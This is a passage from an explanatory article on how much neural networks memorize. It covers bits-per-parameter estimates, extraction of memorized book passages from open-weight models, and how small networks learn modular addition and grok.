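Three studies from 2026 found lower figures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye adapted the method to small transformers, the type of network used in language models, and trained them on random labels. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random sequences of 100 binary digits and counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues used random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and required the model to recall every one.

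| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---:|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger datasets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary digits | 0.5 to 1 |

Estimates such as 3.6 bits per parameter depend on training as well as on architecture. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Even the highest of these estimates is less than a quarter of the 16 bits available in each parameter, and by any of them Llama is far too small to memorize its whole training text.

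Basareh and colleagues also dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In their experiments, the width needed to memorize N facts grew only as the logarithm of N. This result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of adjustable numbers for every subject, relation and object. For 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. But when they counted all parameters, the number of bits per parameter levelled off at about 2 for the larger datasets, so total capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

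Nguyen and colleagues also tested where a model stores memorized sequences. They trained a model with one attention layer and a feed-forward network on one set of sequences and then on a second set, and it forgot the first. When they restored the old feed-forward weights but kept the new attention weights, the model again predicted the first set better than chance. Attention seems to identify the sequence, and the feed-forward network supplies the stored continuation. Together they resemble a lookup table, although the network does not need a separate neuron for each answer.

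### Passages stored word for word

A model can recall some texts perfectly even if its average capacity per token is small. At 4.3 bits per token, which corresponds to a loss of 2.99, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 430,000 bits, less than two millionths of Llama's estimated capacity.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such texts in 200 books and 14 models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and counted the passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of continuing with exactly the next 50. This threshold is strict, because a model that gave each correct token a probability of 80% would produce all 50 with a probability of only 0.0014%.

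Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random passages from the Books3 collection, part of its training data, passed the test. But passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to generate almost the entire book. They had to supply a new chapter heading whenever it stopped, but gave it no further text from the book. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

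Reproducing a text does not always prove memorization. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data. A follow-up study, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by comparing training text with similar text from after training ended. OLMo 2 32B is suitable for this because its training data are public. Given 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article, it reproduced the next ten exactly in 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also in about 1.8% of the later passages. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Long exact matches are therefore good evidence of memorization, but short ones often are not.

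A model can also memorize more text than it readily reproduces. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author for comparison. Passages that the model would probably produce word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%.

### Two solutions to modular addition

Nobody can list every text a language model might face, but researchers can test a network on every input to a small arithmetic problem, such as addition modulo 113. The answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on the others.

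Even with squaring neurons, which Pinkus's theorem excludes, one hidden layer can solve this problem in two very different ways. The input has 226 coordinates. For the pair (a, b), x_a and y_b are 1 and the rest are 0. The product x_a y_b equals 1 for this pair and 0 for every other pair, and two squaring neurons can compute it using the earlier identity for uv. With two neurons for each training pair, the network is a table that can store any answers, right or wrong. For a pair outside the training set, all its outputs are zero.

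The other solution computes the sum with only eight neurons. Choose a frequency ω = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number from 1 to 112, and treat ωa and ωb as angles. Then

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb),

and sin(ω(a + b)) is likewise a combination of two products. Two squaring neurons compute each of the four products, with cosines and sines as hidden weights. For each possible answer c, the output weights then combine the results into

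cos(ω(a + b − c)).

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder, so the eight neurons produce the correct answer for all 12,769 pairs. The nearest wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less, but adding more frequencies widens the gap. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) credits Gromov with a solution that has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, each using a single frequency.

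A network can learn this method without anyone building it in. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found it in the weights of a one-layer transformer. The network used five frequencies, and its feed-forward layer computed the cosines and sines of ω(a + b). When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the corresponding formulas, its performance did not get worse and sometimes improved.

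The network first memorized the training pairs. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts that compute the sum formed gradually while the memorized solution was still present. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then removed the memorized solution because it was more complex. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped only during this last phase, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Because the network already answered the training pairs correctly before the jump, finding out which solution it was using required testing it on new pairs or inspecting its weights.

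Transformers do not always memorize their training data before they learn the underlying rule. Song and Ye trained transformers of different sizes on modular division and, separately, on random labels with the same information content. Smaller models learned division without first memorizing the training pairs, even when they had enough capacity to do so. Larger models memorized first, which Song and Ye attribute to their memorizing faster. By their fitted formula, a model needs about 37 passes to memorize random data that fill a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 if the data fill half of it.

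Inspection can mislead even in small networks. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication suggested that networks used nearly all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simpler method by writing each nonzero number as a power of a fixed number g. Since gⁱ·gʲ = gⁱ⁺ʲ, multiplication becomes addition of the exponents, and only a few frequencies remain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites evidence that networks trained with different settings can learn different methods for the same addition problem.

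These experiments do not show which kind of solution a large language model uses for a given answer. Modular addition has one short rule that covers every case, while text mixes grammar and arithmetic with facts that no rule could supply. A single model can also both memorize and generalize. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter* but continues most other books with new wording. To find out whether a model has memorized a particular passage, researchers still need a comparison with text it has not seen.
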